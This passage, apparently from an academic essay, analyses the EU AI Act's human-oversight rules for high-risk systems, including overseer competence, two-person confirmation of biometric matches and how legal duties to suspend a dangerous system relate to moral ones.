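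Critics of laws like the AI Act complain that they require an overseer without ensuring that she can oversee. Even if the provider supplies a manual, a warning about over-reliance and a stop button, and the deployer appoints somebody with training and authority, she may still be unable to tell a dangerous answer from a safe one. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum for how often overseers must catch dangerous answers, or requires anybody to measure how often they do. Training alone may not help much, since faulty advice misled the doctors in Pakistan even after a 20-hour course.

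Article 14 comes closest to a numerical requirement in its rule for remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police, migration and border work. If each person rejects 45 percent of wrong matches and 18 percent of correct ones, the rates estimated earlier from Berger and colleagues' data, and their mistakes are independent, together they would reject 1 − 0.55², or about 70 percent, of the wrong matches and 1 − 0.82², or about 33 percent, of the correct ones. The second person helps, but many more correct matches are rejected too. If each person instead rejected half of all matches at random, together they would reject 75 percent of both kinds, and a surviving match would be no more likely to be correct than before.

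The July amendment seems to strengthen the complaint. Companies once had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI. Under the amended text, they only have to take measures to support the development of that literacy, and they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act makes the overseer's capacity a requirement rather than an assumption. Article 26 obliges deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A clinic that appoints someone who can't do the job has not complied. If nobody could do the job, the provider has not built a system that people can effectively oversee, and the lawful course is to defer its use. These provisions put no duty on the overseer personally, so the provider and the deployer are responsible for the failure.

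How far this reply succeeds depends on what "effectively" means. A provider could argue that the clinic's overseer knows the system's main limitation, that one answer in a hundred is dangerous, and can block all its answers with a button. It could also argue that the Act requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate". But Article 14 mentions detecting anomalies, which the overseer can't do. The article also requires safeguards to be built into the system only "when technically feasible", but doesn't put that condition on the basic requirement that people can oversee the system effectively. The stricter reading therefore seems better, though the Commission has yet to settle much of this in guidelines.

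Baum and colleagues offer another way to meet the complaint. They draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's division of a supervisor's work into planning a task, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. Monitoring is the hardest to sustain, which is one reason they shift the work towards planning and learning. They think this is arguably in line with Article 14. The article requires oversight while a system is in use, and on their account an agent's period of use includes the instructions at the start of each task and the inspection at the end. An overseer who can't recognise a dangerous answer might therefore still satisfy the law by keeping the system away from medication questions and checking what happened to patients. This defence fails for harms that the overseer can't detect even on inspection.

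### From legal duties to moral ones

The two EU laws show that legislators can write a workable evidence-relative duty. The main weakness of such a duty is that ignorance might excuse too much, and the laws reduce it by requiring others to supply the evidence. They do not show that moral duties depend on evidence. An objectivist can support the duty to suspend because people can act only on the signs they have, so a rule based on those signs will prevent more harm than a rule to stop whenever a system is in fact dangerous. A prospectivist can support liability without fault because it spreads losses fairly. Both can therefore support the two laws without changing their views on what the clinic's overseer ought to do.

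Legislators also have to consider what inspectors can prove, what companies can afford and what national governments will accept. A manufacturer might owe compensation for an undiscoverable defect in Finland and nothing for the same defect in Germany, but it would be strange if its moral duty to test the product differed between the two countries.

The law can still affect what an overseer morally ought to do. If it gives her the authority to stop a system, patients may reasonably rely on her to use it, and her employer has less excuse for ignoring her. But some moral duties exist before any law imposes them. A clinic that has good reason in December 2026 to think its system is injuring an unacceptable number of patients ought to suspend it immediately, although Article 26 won't apply until 2 December 2027 at the earliest.
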